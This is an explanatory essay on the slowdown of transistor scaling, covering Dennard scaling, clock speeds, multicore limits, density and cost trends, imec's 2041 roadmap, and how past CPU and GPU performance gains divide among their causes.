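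Thresholds used to be around 800 millivolts, where leakage is negligible, so for a long time manufacturers could keep lowering them. Lowering the threshold from 800 to 300 millivolts multiplies leakage 100,000-fold. By the "90 nm" process of the early 2000s, leakage had become a noticeable part of a chip's total power, and manufacturers almost stopped lowering the threshold.

The supply voltage then had to stop falling too. The current through a switched-on transistor depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold, so lowering only the supply voltage makes the transistor slower. The software researcher Derek Jones puts the practical minimum at around 1 volt in his Shape of Code blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). Jones adds that the insulating layer under the gate also leaked once it was less than about seven atoms thick. Manufacturers solved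 that problem in 2007 with a new insulating material, which let transistors keep shrinking, but the supply voltage still didn't fall.

If the voltage stays fixed for one generation, the energy per switch falls only as much as the capacitance does, to 71% of its previous value instead of 36%. Raising the clock speed 1.4-fold then leaves the power per transistor unchanged. Since 1.96 times as many transistors fit in the same area, the power per unit of area nearly doubles.

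| After one generation (k = 1.4) | Voltage falls with size | Voltage fixed, faster clock | Voltage fixed, same power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Clock speed | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.71 |
| Energy per switch | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Power per unit of area | 1.00 | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| Switches per second per unit of area | 2.74 | 2.74 | 1.40 |

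To keep power constant, a designer can slow the clock to 71% of its old speed, or raise it 1.4-fold and use only half the chip. The National Research Council describes the second option. Both give 1.4 times as many switches per second, because at fixed power this number depends only on the energy each switch uses. Over five generations, the gain is 5.4-fold instead of 156-fold. Manufacturers did somewhat better than this because they continued to lower voltages slightly.

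Sources date the end of Dennard scaling anywhere from 2004 to 2007, probably because voltage scaling slowed over several generations.

### Counts, clocks and programs after 2004

In 2004 Intel cancelled its projects for faster single-core processors, and the clock speed of commercial chips has only about doubled since 2002. Only one core of Intel's i9-14900K can run stably at 6.0 GHz, and the tester in jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026) chose to run it at 5.7 GHz. *All-optical computing with beyond 100-GHz clock rates* (2025) reports that enthusiasts running chips beyond their rated speed had reached 9.1 GHz by March 2024. Transistors can evidently switch faster than they do in ordinary products, which fits the view that heat sets the limit.

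Transistor counts kept rising, from 40 million in the Pentium 4 of 2000 to 90 billion in Apple's M3 Max of 2023, according to a table from Aalto University. That is a doubling about every two years, but the rate depends on which chips are compared. The standard textbook, Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis's *Computer Architecture* (2025), uses Apple's smaller M2, which has 20 billion transistors, and finds a count about a fifth of what Moore's law predicts. Even the M2 has 500 times as many transistors as the Pentium 4, while clock speed rose only a few-fold.

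The textbook also gives yearly growth rates for processor speed on the SPEC integer benchmarks, a standard set of programs. The clock speed rates below come from an earlier edition of the same chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019).

| Period | Program speed, growth per year | Doubling time | Clock speed, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 years | Under 15% |
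| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | Almost 40% |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | Under 2% |
| 2011–2015 | Under 12% | Over 6 years | Under 2% |
| Since 2015 | 9% | 8 years | Under 2% |

The most recent rate is somewhat uncertain. The 2019 edition put growth since 2015 at 3.5% a year, "doubling every 20 years!", and many people have repeated that figure as proof that processors had stopped improving. But three years were too few to establish a trend, and the new edition, with more years of data, gives a rate of 9%.

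The other problem is that these rates include some gains from using several cores. Since 2007 the highest scores have come from machines whose software automatically splits some of the work among cores. The chart in the new edition reaches almost 90,000 times the speed of the VAX-11/780, a computer from the late 1970s. *How Many VAXes Fit in the Palms of Your Hands* reports that a single core of a 2021 system ran the original 1989 tests about 17,800 times as fast as the VAX. Some of that fivefold gap must come from differences in the programs and software, but the chart probably overstates what a single core can do.

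Jones's independent estimates in Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) show growth of about 26% a year on the benchmarks introduced in 1992 and 1995, 14% on those of 2000 and 2007, and 10.5% on the 2017 version. The figure for the 1990s is half the textbook's, most likely because Jones fits a line through many ordinary machines while the textbook follows the fastest one each year. For recent years both methods give roughly 10%, so processors are still getting faster, but at about a fifth of the peak yearly rate.

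Growth in performance per dollar also slowed, from 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 to 8% a year between 2008 and 2013, according to Thompson (2020), who studies the economics of computing at MIT.

With clock speeds nearly flat, the remaining gains came mostly from larger caches (fast memory on the chip), better prediction of which instruction comes next, and faster links to main memory. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) fitted a statistical model to 9,161 benchmark results from 2017 to 2024. The difference between the slowest and fastest clocks in the data, 1.7 and 4.7 GHz, changed the score by only about 22%, while the difference between the slowest and fastest memory changed it by a factor of two. The title is too strong, though, because the model probably understates the effect of clock speed. The results probably list rated speeds, and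 processors often run faster than that.

### Many cores and Amdahl's law

Designers still had more transistors to use in each generation, but using them for one larger core was inefficient. By a rule of thumb at Intel, doubling the transistors in a core made it only about 50% faster. The larger core also used more energy per instruction. Leaving aside improvements in manufacturing, the Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as Intel's much older i486 but used 23 times the power, or roughly 4 times the energy per instruction.

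Two simpler cores can do up to twice the work of one for about twice the power. So from the mid-2000s, manufacturers put several cores on each chip. But a program benefits only if programmers can divide its work into parts that run at the same time.

Amdahl's law gives the limit on how much extra cores can speed up a program. If a share s of the program's running time is serial, meaning its steps must run one after another, then n cores speed it up by a factor of 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n). Suppose a program runs for 100 seconds on one core, and 10 of those seconds are serial. On 8 cores, the other 90 seconds shrink to 11.25, so the program takes 21.25 seconds and runs 4.7 times as fast. On 64 cores, it runs 8.8 times as fast. No number of cores can make it more than 10 times as fast, because the 10 serial seconds remain.

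Going from 8 to 64 cores here takes eight times as many transistors but less than doubles the speed. This is the main reason ordinary programs gained so little from the transistors added over the past twenty years.

Amdahl's law allows large speed-ups for some programs, because s depends on the program. Almost none of the work in multiplying large matrices is serial. If s is 0.01%, 1,000 cores give a 909-fold speed-up. For such work, adding transistors to a processor can increase its speed almost in proportion, as long as it has enough power and can fetch data quickly enough. GPUs do this kind of work, and their performance grew much faster than that of CPUs over these years.

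### Chips that cannot power all their transistors

Extra cores don't remove the heat problem. In the worked example with fixed voltage and a faster clock, only half the transistors can run at once within the old power limit after one generation, and only about an eighth after three. If the clock stays at its old speed, the share is 71% after one generation and 36% after three. Engineers call the unpowered part dark silicon.

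Real chips are not as dark as these figures suggest, because voltages fell a little, the large areas used for memory need less power than arithmetic circuits, and cooling has improved. The B200 is rated at up to 1,000 watts, more than seven times the limit for air cooling that the National Research Council gave in 2011, although it spreads that power over two large dies. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Power First Approach* reports that large parts of a chip are dark at any time and predicts that stacking chips will make this worse, but it gives no measurements.

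Dark transistors can still be useful. Designers who can't power every transistor at once have a good reason to include specialized circuits. A phone's processor, for example, can have separate circuits for video, photographs and AI, each of which does one job with little energy and stays off the rest of the time.

### The separation of count and speed

In the mid-2000s, clock speeds levelled off while transistor counts kept rising. Thompson calculated that if clock speeds had followed their earlier trend, a chip in 2018 would have run at about 270 GHz. The real one had six cores at 4 GHz. A forecast of clock speed based on transistor counts would have been too high by a factor of nearly 70, even though the counts rose roughly as expected.

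Jones calls Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law, because a chip that kept gaining transistors without it would eventually melt. The evidence since 2007 supports a weaker claim, since manufacturers kept adding transistors after Dennard scaling ended but could no longer run all of them at ever higher speeds. Clock speeds had risen along with transistor counts because voltage was falling, and they stopped keeping pace when voltage stopped falling.

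This history shows that the number of transistors doesn't by itself determine how fast a computer is. It is much weaker evidence that computers could keep improving if the number stopped rising, because most of the improvements that replaced rising clock speeds, including extra cores, larger caches and GPUs, also needed more transistors. In that respect, computing may depend more on the count now than it did in the 1990s, when shrinking the transistors made a chip faster even if their number stayed the same.

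If transistors stopped shrinking now, on the other hand, computing would lose less than it would have in the past. At fixed power, each generation of shrinking used to bring a 2.74-fold gain. It now brings about 1.4-fold, or somewhat more where the voltage can still fall a little. Today's gain comes entirely from using less energy per switch, so adding more transistors of the same size can't replace it. Doubling the number of transistors at the same speed and voltage doubles the power used.

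## Measuring the slowdown in transistor scaling and projecting its end

The 1.4-fold gain per generation holds only if density doubles each time. Recent generations have fallen short of doubling, and they arrive further apart than before. The size of the slowdown depends on the measure. The number of transistors on the largest chips is still rising fairly fast, density is rising slowly, and the cost per transistor may hardly be falling.

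### Counts

In November 2026, MIT released a public database of CPUs and GPUs. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, had started collecting the CPU records about five years earlier and later worked with Thompson at MIT (Koomey 2026, *MIT processor database just released*). A month before the release, Koomey used the data to argue that Moore's law is "definitely slowing" (Koomey 2026, *What's next for computing?*). His chart shows the geometric mean of the transistor counts of each year's CPUs from 1975 to 2025. (A geometric mean is an average taken on a logarithmic scale, so a few giant chips don't dominate it.) The chart also has a straight line fitted to all fifty years and another showing a doubling every two years.

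The gap between those two lines measures the average shortfall since 1975. Showing that growth has slowed also requires comparing the earlier years with the later ones. The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an automated analysis of Wikipedia's list of microprocessors, includes this comparison. In its data, transistor counts doubled every 2.12 years from 1970 to 2026. The doubling time was 2.08 years in the earlier half of the data and 2.44 years in the later half.

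That difference would cut ten years of growth from 28-fold to 17-fold, but it isn't statistically significant (p = 0.16), and the analysis is headlined Moore's law "still holds". The test was too weak to support that headline, because transistor counts are now so scattered that a moderate slowdown is hard to detect. The year of release explains 88% of the variation in counts in the earlier half but only 35% in the later half, probably because a "microprocessor" can now be anything from a small phone chip to a large server package. Koomey's yearly averages reduce the scatter, but they can drift if the mix of chips on sale changes. Growth in the typical count has probably slowed mildly.

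Small differences in the doubling time also compound over decades. After fifty years, doubling every two years gives a chip 2.7 times as many transistors as doubling every 2.12 years.

A larger error comes from comparing a package of two dies with a single die. In 2022 Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* cited Apple's M1 Ultra, which has 114 billion transistors, as evidence that counts were still doubling every two years. Doubling every two years from the 2,300 transistors of Intel's 4004 in 1971 gives 109 billion in 2022, slightly below the M1 Ultra's count. But the M1 Ultra consists of two dies with 57 billion transistors each, so a single die has only about half the number that the trend predicts.

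The growth rate for NVIDIA's chips depends heavily on whether transistors are counted per package or per die. From the H100 of 2022 to the B200 of 2024, the count per package rose from 80 billion to 208 billion, equivalent to doubling every year and a half. The B200 has two dies, so the count per die rose only from 80 billion to 104 billion, equivalent to doubling every 5.3 years. The count on the largest dies grew faster over a longer period, doubling every 2.7 years between Intel's biggest processor in 2004, with 592 million transistors, and a single B200 die.

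Even that rate will be hard to keep up, because the largest dies have reached the reticle limit of 858 mm² and can gain transistors only as fast as density rises. According to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), the lenses in the next printing machines shrink the mask pattern eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold. With a mask of the same size, one exposure then covers only half the area, about 429 mm². A manufacturer that wants a larger die will have to join two exposures accurately or use the older machines.

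### Density

An outsider can measure transistor density by dividing a chip's transistor count by its area, as in the earlier comparison of the A100 and H100. Engineers also compare processes directly by multiplying two lengths, the gate pitch and the cell height. The gate pitch is the distance from the centre of one transistor gate to the centre of the next, and it largely sets how wide a standard cell is. The cell height is the cell's other dimension. Their product is a basic footprint, although real cells are several gate pitches wide and vary with their function.

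Process names can be misleading about these lengths. Intel's newest process is called 18A, for 18 angstroms, or 1.8 nm. Its gate pitch is 50 nm, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with 45 nm for TSMC's "3 nm" process. Intel's most compact 18A cells are 160 nm high, so the basic footprint is 50 × 160 = 8,000 nm². For a typical "2 nm" process, imec assumes 48 × 132 = 6,336 nm². The 18A footprint is therefore 26% larger, although the name suggests a smaller one.

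Finished products confirm that density is growing slowly. In the four years or so after late 2021, the densest chips on sale became only about 35% denser, mostly through TSMC's "3 nm" process. At that rate, density would double every nine years.

Nine years is probably too pessimistic, because the comparison ends just before the first "2 nm" chips. Density rises in steps, so the result can depend heavily on the dates an analyst chooses. If a new process arrives every three years and makes chips 1.5 times as dense, density doubles every 5.1 years on average. But a three-year period that starts just before one step and ends just after the next includes both steps and gives a doubling time of 2.6 years, while one that falls between two steps shows no growth. Analysts can avoid this problem by fitting a line through several generations or comparing chips at the same point in the cycle.

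Comparing different kinds of chip causes a similar problem. Designers of fast server chips often choose larger cells, which on Intel's 18A are 190 nm high instead of 160. Phone chips tend to be denser. Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro, which is already in phones, has 238 million transistors per mm², according to 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026), a Chinese news report. Comparing it with NVIDIA's H100, which has 98 million, suggests that density has doubled every three years since 2022, whereas comparing the H100 with NVIDIA's B200 gives a doubling every five to seven years. Huawei also raised its chip's density by 53.5% by stacking circuits in layers, which doesn't rely on smaller transistors.

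Logic and memory have scaled differently. A large part of a modern processor is SRAM, the fast memory used for caches, which normally stores each bit in six transistors. TSMC and Intel both report an SRAM density of about 38 megabits per mm² for their newest processes, just under 20% more than before, after several years in which density barely increased.

SRAM shrinks less readily than logic because engineers had already packed the six transistors in each cell very tightly, so the layout improvements that make logic cells shorter help SRAM less. Small random differences between neighbouring transistors also matter more in memory, where a mismatch can corrupt a bit. In the talk *Moore's Law: A Path Going Forward*, Intel's head of manufacturing, Holt (2016), explained that these differences set the lowest voltage at which SRAM works.

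Suppose half of a chip is logic and half is SRAM, and a new process makes logic 1.6 times as dense and SRAM 1.2 times. The same circuits then need 0.5/1.6 + 0.5/1.2 = 0.73 of the old area, so the whole chip is 1.37 times as dense. If SRAM didn't shrink at all, the chip would be only 1.23 times as dense. In the first case, SRAM also grows from 50% to 57% of the chip, so its slower scaling limits the next generation's gain slightly more. A manufacturer that advertises only its gain in logic density can therefore lead buyers to overestimate the gain for the whole chip, even if the advertised figure is accurate.

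### Cost

The cost of a transistor is the price of a wafer divided by the number of working transistors cut from it:

cost per transistor = wafer price ÷ (good dies per wafer × transistors per die)

If die size and yield stay fixed, the cost per transistor falls only if density rises by a larger factor than the wafer price. The table starts from Epoch AI's figures for the B200, which assume a $17,000 wafer, 64 dies of about 800 mm² per wafer and a 60% yield. The other rows are hypothetical cases in which a new process raises the wafer price by 50%.

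| Process and die | Good dies per wafer | Transistors per die | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old process, $17,000 wafer | 38 | 104 billion | $4.26 |
| New process, 1.6 times as dense, same die size | 38 | 166 billion | $3.99 |
| The same, but yield falls to 50% | 32 | 166 billion | $4.79 |
| New process, 1.35 times as dense, same die size | 38 | 140 billion | $4.73 |
| The same, but with a smaller die | 59 | 104 billion | $4.14 |

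In the last row, the designer keeps 104 billion transistors and shrinks the die to 593 mm². With the same number of defects per unit of area, the yield rises from 60% to 68%, which is enough to turn an 11% increase in cost into a 3% fall. Whether the new process makes transistors cheaper can therefore depend on the die size a company chooses, even if the wafers are identical.

Manufacturers rarely publish wafer prices, so outsiders have only partial evidence of costs. Holt reported in 2016 that the cost of a given area of chip had risen with each generation, and recently faster than before, but that Intel had increased density enough to compensate. He also said the price per transistor had fallen 60,000-fold between the 4004 and a "14 nm" Core i5, or by half about every 2.8 years. Intel had an interest in defending its own factories, but Mack, working independently, also estimated in 2015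 that transistors were getting cheaper, by about 17% a year.

Claims that transistors have since stopped getting cheaper are less precise. In its 2022 article Tom's Hardware rejected the idea that they still get cheaper, mainly because designing a chip had become so expensive. The formula above doesn't include design costs, and their effect on the cost of each chip depends on how many are sold. Designing a chip for $500 million adds $500 to the cost of each chip if a million are sold, and $5 if 100 million are sold. PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap* calls rising cost the strongest argument that Moore's law is over, and points to the price of graphics cards. Those prices are poor evidence, because most of what buyers pay for a chip like the B200 is the seller's margin.

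Manufacturing has become more expensive. When a pattern is too fine for one exposure, the factory has to print the layer twice, which takes longer and makes defects more likely. The machines that can print it in one exposure cost about $400 million each. The cost per transistor is probably still falling for some chips, though far more slowly than before, and it has probably roughly levelled off for the largest dies. Public data don't rule out a faster fall or a rise.

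### What keeps the parts from shrinking

The most familiar way to shrink a transistor is to shorten its gate, which has to block current between the terminals on either side when the transistor is off. As the terminals get closer together, their electric fields reach further under the gate and more current leaks through. Manufacturers have responded by wrapping the gate around more of the channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current. In the FinFET, which Always Be Curious dates to about the "14 nm" generation, the gate covers three sides of an upright fin. In the nanosheet transistors now entering production, it surrounds thin horizontal sheets on all four sides.

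The gate is only part of the gate pitch, which also includes a metal contact with an insulating spacer on each side. As a rough example, a 42 nm pitch might consist of a 14 nm gate, a 16 nm contact and two 6 nm spacers. If engineers cut the gate to 5 nm, close to the limit in Constantin's essay, and changed nothing else, the pitch would fall to 33 nm and density would rise by 27%. Even reaching the physical limit on gate length would therefore increase density by less than one generation of shrinking used to.

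The contacts and spacers are hard to shrink because, past some point, making them smaller makes the transistor worse. A narrower contact has more resistance, which reduces the current the transistor can deliver. A thinner spacer increases the capacitance between the gate and the contact, so each switch takes longer and uses more energy.

Wires have a similar problem. Halving a wire's width, thickness and length at least doubles its resistance. Dennard noted the resulting delay as a minor exception in 1974, but engineers at imec now call it a bottleneck. Metal pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires, was 40 nm in the "7 nm" generation, according to Bits&Chips' *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age*. It is 22 nm in imec's current "2 nm" generation.

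Printing is less of an obstacle than Constantin's argument about the wavelength of light implies. The most advanced machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The finest lines they can draw in one exposure depend on the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect. At an aperture of 0.33 the machines resolve 13 nm, and at 0.55 they resolve 8 nm, well below the wavelength. By the same proportion, the 0.75 aperture that ASML has proposed would resolve a little under 6 nm. Factories can also make finer patterns by printing a layer more than once, so this kind of limit mainly raises costs.

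### imec's plan to 2041

In May 2026 imec published a roadmap that runs from "2 nm" (N2) to "2 angstroms" (A2, or 0.2 nm) in 2041. Chip makers and their suppliers develop much of their technology together at imec, so the roadmap reflects what the industry is working on, but no company has promised to follow it. The footprints and densities in this table come from multiplying imec's two dimensions.

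| Process name | Year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Footprint (nm²) | Logic density, N2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 6,336 | 1.00 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 | 1.22 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 4,116 | 1.54 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 3,360 | 1.89 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 | 2.36 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 | 3.25 |

From the N2 node to A3, the length in the node's name falls by 85%, while the gate pitch falls by 19%. Logic density rises 3.25-fold in twelve years, doubling about every seven years. If it doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would rise 64-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 82% of the planned gain comes from shorter cells and 18% from reducing the gate pitch, which stays the same between A10 and A5.

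imec plans to shorten the cells partly by running fewer wires across them, from six tracks at N2 to three at A3. Moving the power supply to the back of the chip helps with this, because it frees space among the signal wires on the front. From A7 onwards the plan also relies on a new kind of transistor pair.

Logic gates use two types of transistor, n and p, that switch on at opposite gate voltages. Today the two types sit side by side with a gap between them. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) stacks one on top of the other, so the gap takes up no area. According to Always Be Curious, Intel's experiments suggest that stacking would make logic circuits 30% to 50% smaller. That would make them 1.4 to 2 times as dense.

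imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* makes clear how modest the aim is in other respects. Its researchers simulated a ring of 15 inverters, the simplest logic gates, with cells of the sizes planned for A7, A5 and A3. Their target was to keep the ring as fast as the generations shrank, without letting the power per unit of area rise too far. At A7 they could match the speed of an N2 circuit by reducing unwanted capacitance. At A5 they had to reshape the gate as well, and at A3 they also had to cut the silicon for the two types of transistor along different crystal directions, which raised the useful current by up to 20%. So the plan has each generation fitting more transistors into the same area, with little or no improvement in how fast they switch.

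Laboratories have made working CFETs, including small test circuits. TSMC has shown a circuit with about a thousand transistors, and IBM demonstrated its own "0.7 nm" stacked design in June 2026, with production possible in five years at the earliest, 快科技 reports. No manufacturer has announced a date for mass production. imec's researchers acknowledge that companies are reluctant to switch because a new type of transistor requires huge spending on tools and might last only one generation.

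In May the roadmap listed CFETs as the leading candidate for A7 in 2033. But in November imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said they wouldn't be commercially viable until A5 in 2036. If that is right, manufacturers must reach A7's cell height with ordinary nanosheets or wait for CFETs.

At the end of the roadmap, imec replaces the silicon channel with a material a few atoms thick, which a gate can control more easily. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that imec, ASML and TSMC made such transistors at a 50 nm pitch with standard production tools, and that 94% of them worked. Complete processors are much further behind. Those built so far have about as many transistors as the Intel 4004 of 1971 and run roughly 100 times slower than comparable silicon, according to *Chips in the Flatland* (2026).

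### How earlier forecasts turned out

People have predicted the end of transistor shrinking too early. The industry's official 2015 roadmap, the last International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, forecast that making transistors smaller would stop being worth the money by 2021 and that manufacturers would keep raising density by stacking, according to Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016). Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors after 2021. If imec is right that the gate pitch will stall in about 2030, the forecast was roughly a decade early, though it may still prove right about stacking.

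Timetables for particular generations have been wrong in the other direction. In 2022 imec expected the A7 generation in 2030 and CFETs in about 2032. eeNews Europe's *imec charts path beyond 1nm* gives imec's earlier dates as 2028 for A10 and 2036 for A2.

| Milestone | Earlier imec date | imec date in 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A10 | 2028 | 2030–31 | 2–3 years |
| A7 | 2030 | 2033 | 3 years |
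| CFETs in production | about 2032 | 2036 | about 4 years |
| A2 | 2036 | 2041 | 5 years |

CFETs are still ten years away, as they were in 2022, and A2 has gone from 14 years away to 15. Some of this comes from longer gaps between generations. In *20 year roadmap tearing down walls* (Singer, 2022), Luc Van den hove, then head of imec, proposed a new generation every two to two and a half years. The new roadmap averages two and a half, and Tom's Hardware observes that chip makers now typically take three. Wccftech's *Sub 1nm process node technology won't arrive till 2034* describes another roadmap from 2026 with even later dates, putting A3 in 2040 and atom-thin channels in 2043.

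The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which succeeded the 2015 roadmap, has slipped in the same way. Its planners once expected wires with a half-pitch (half the distance between their centres) of 8 nm in 2028, and now expect them in 2033. This delay is harder to interpret, because a missed date can mean either that engineers couldn't make the feature smaller or that they found a cheaper alternative. Manufacturers had less need for finer wires once they found that they could save area by moving power lines to the back of the chip and by improving packaging. The expected need for ASML's 0.55-aperture machines has also moved later. In 2022 the company expected the industry to need them at "2 nm", but imec now expects them at A14, and TSMC doesn't plan to use them even there.

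Density is a better test because it includes the substitutes. One forecaster argued in late 2021 that scaling was healthier than its critics thought and that physical limits left far more room than people usually claimed. Four years later, he found a stark lack of progress in density, though it was no further below the trend than it had often been just before a major new process. He had badly underestimated the problem with SRAM. He also thought he had given too much weight to exotic new technologies, since dull extensions of existing ones usually win. He had claimed that stacking could multiply effective density many times over, and he considered this still too speculative to judge.

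Transistor scaling has been delayed repeatedly but has not stopped suddenly, and a forecast based on imec's plan should allow for more delays. If the steps from N2 to A3 take 18 years rather than 12, logic density will grow 6.8% a year instead of 10%. Over ten years, that gives a 1.9-fold gain, compared with 2.7-fold on imec's schedule and 32-fold at Moore's two-year pace. The density of a whole chip would increase less than that of its logic, because SRAM density grows more slowly. The main risk to this slower forecast is that CFETs never reach production. In that case, the plan has little beyond A10, where logic is 1.5 times as dense as today, or at best A7, where it is 1.9 times as dense.

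### Three different endings

"Transistors stop shrinking" can describe at least three situations, and they have different consequences for computing.

| Case | What has stopped | What can continue | Outlook in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of shrinking | Gate pitch and wire pitch stay flat for several generations | Density, through shorter cells and stacked transistors | Gate pitch due to stall in about 2030; wires due to shrink into the late 2030s |
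| End of density growth | Transistors per mm² of chip stay flat across new processes, even with stacking | Total transistors, by using more silicon | Not before the 2040s on imec's plan; possibly the early 2030s if CFETs fail |
| End of falling cost | A working transistor costs as much on each new process as on the last | Size and density, for buyers willing to pay | May already have happened for the largest dies |

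Shrinking, rising density and falling cost can end in any order. Stacking, as in Huawei's phone chip, could keep density rising long after transistors stop shrinking. Cost per transistor could stop falling while transistors are still getting smaller and denser. imec's plan raises logic density by about 10% a year, and Mack estimated that the cost of a given area of chip also rose by about 10% a year in the decade to 2015. If both rates held, the cost per transistor would fall by only about 0.3% a year.

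Cost could also keep falling after density stops rising, because the formula includes wafer price and yield, which both usually improve as a process ages and its factory pays off its machines. If the price of a B200-type wafer fell from $17,000 to $10,000 and the yield rose from 60% to 75%, a billion transistors of the same size would cost $2.00 instead of $4.26.

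## Dividing past performance gains among their causes

The slowdown in transistor scaling matters more if transistors account for more of the past improvement in computers. Estimates of that share for specialized chips range from 13% to over 90%. Researchers mostly agree on how fast the chips are, but they count different things as the transistors' contribution and study different years. To compare their results, one can divide the logarithm of each factor by the logarithm of the total gain, as in the H100 example.

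### Processors since 1985

A Stanford research group spent three decades collecting data on 790 commercial processors from 17 manufacturers. In *CPU DB*, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues used this data to estimate how fast each design would have run on a different manufacturing process. They compared how quickly gates switch on each process, measured by the time an inverter takes to drive four copies of itself. They assume that halving this time would let the same design run at twice the clock speed.

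A faster clock alone doesn't speed up a program in proportion, because the processor spends more of its cycles waiting for main memory. The group therefore assumed that designers would quadruple the on-chip cache each time the clock speed doubled. By a rule of thumb, this halves the number of main memory accesses, which keeps the share of time spent waiting constant. The method leaves out delays in long wires, which the group admits is slightly optimistic. The group attributes any improvement that remains after this adjustment to design or software.

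Manufacturing and design contributed nearly equally to the gains in processor performance since Intel's 386 of 1985. Design and software together made processors about 100 times as fast, and manufacturing probably contributed somewhat less. The group notes that processors would run at only about 500 MHz if clock speeds had risen no faster than gate speeds. The first 386 ran at 16 MHz, so gates had become about 31 times as fast. On these figures, manufacturing accounts for 43% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

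That 43% covers only the speed of the transistors, whose number rose 16,000-fold over the same 25 years. Shrinking accounted for a factor of almost 4,000, or 86% of that growth, compared with about a third in Moore's 1975 breakdown. Designers used the extra transistors for larger caches and for circuits that work on several instructions at once, and the results are counted as design gains under the Stanford method.

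Danowitz and colleagues also fitted a line to estimate how much the extra transistors contributed. After they adjusted for gate speed, performance rose with the transistor count to the power of 0.37, so a design with 1,000 times as many transistors was about 13 times as fast. Attributing all of this to transistors raises their share from 43% to about 75%. That is probably too high, because it includes the effect of anything else that improved in the same years, such as compilers, the software that translates programs into machine instructions. On one Intel design, scores for one test program, Libquantum, rose 18-fold with no change to the hardware.

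So even for ordinary processors, transistors account for either a little under half or about three-quarters of the performance gains, depending on whether improvements from caches are attributed to transistors.

### NVIDIA's datacentre GPUs

For AI, the record of GPUs is more relevant. Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT collected the specifications of 102 NVIDIA datacentre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They estimated the growth rate of each quantity from the slope of a straight line fitted to its logarithm against the year of release.

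| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peak performance, 16-bit numbers | 62% | 1.43 years |
| Peak performance, 32-bit numbers | 51% | 1.67 years |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Price at release | 15% | 5.0 years |
| Power rating | 5% | About 15 years |

Part of the performance gain came from selling larger and more expensive devices. 16-bit performance per dollar grew 41% a year, doubling every two years. The price data are weak because NVIDIA rarely publishes prices for these chips, and the group had to leave about a third of them out of the per-dollar analysis. The prices are also not adjusted for inflation, which makes the improvement per dollar look slightly smaller than it was.

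Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its main memory, grew much more slowly than arithmetic speed. The number of 16-bit operations a GPU can perform for each byte it fetches rose by about a third every year, which compounds to 17-fold in a decade. A program that performs only a few operations on each number it fetches would have gained little from most of the added arithmetic speed.

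Two earlier analyses by Epoch AI found slower growth in peak performance, at 36% a year for 16-bit numbers and 28% for 32-bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, Epoch AI studied about 170 devices from several companies, including some that few people used, while the MIT group studied only the chips that dominate AI work. Second, Epoch AI fitted separate trends to tensor cores and ordinary arithmetic units, while the MIT group used whichever was faster in each chip, reasoning that the two compete for the same space.

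Both choices are reasonable, but the second counts a one-off jump as yearly growth. NVIDIA's datacentre GPUs had no 16-bit hardware until 2016, so the group used 32-bit speeds for the older ones. The new hardware of 2016 and the tensor cores of 2017 together raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. For the best chip of each year, the group found growth of 69% a year over 18 years. Removing that tenfold jump leaves about 48% a year. The 69% rate describes what buyers got, but anyone who extends it into the future assumes that inventions as large as the tensor core will keep arriving.

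### Peak and delivered performance

The MIT figures are theoretical peaks. NVIDIA calculates them at the chip's highest clock speed, which a GPU can hold only briefly before it exceeds its power rating and has to slow down. A program's speed also depends on the memory, so transistors can contribute much less to actual performance than to the peak.

*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates how much a newer manufacturing process speeds up a program by dividing the program's running time into parts limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth, and by latency, meaning delays that the other two don't explain. For work resembling a large language model, a reasonable split is 64%, 26% and 10%. Moving a chip from a "12 nm" process to "3 nm" makes logic 6.7 times as dense and about 2.2 times as fast, so the arithmetic part speeds up 14.5-fold. The bandwidth part doesn't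 speed up, because the fast memory used with AI chips can be attached to chips made on old or new processes. If the latency part speeds up 2.6-fold, the square root of the gain in density, the new running time is 0.64/14.5 + 0.26 + 0.10/2.6, or 0.34 of the old one, and the program runs 2.9 times as fast.

Three generations of doubling would have suggested an eightfold gain. The model's predictions were fairly close to measurements on real hardware. For the language model BERT, it predicted that NVIDIA's A100 would be 2.3 times as fast as the older V100, and the measured figure was 2.1.

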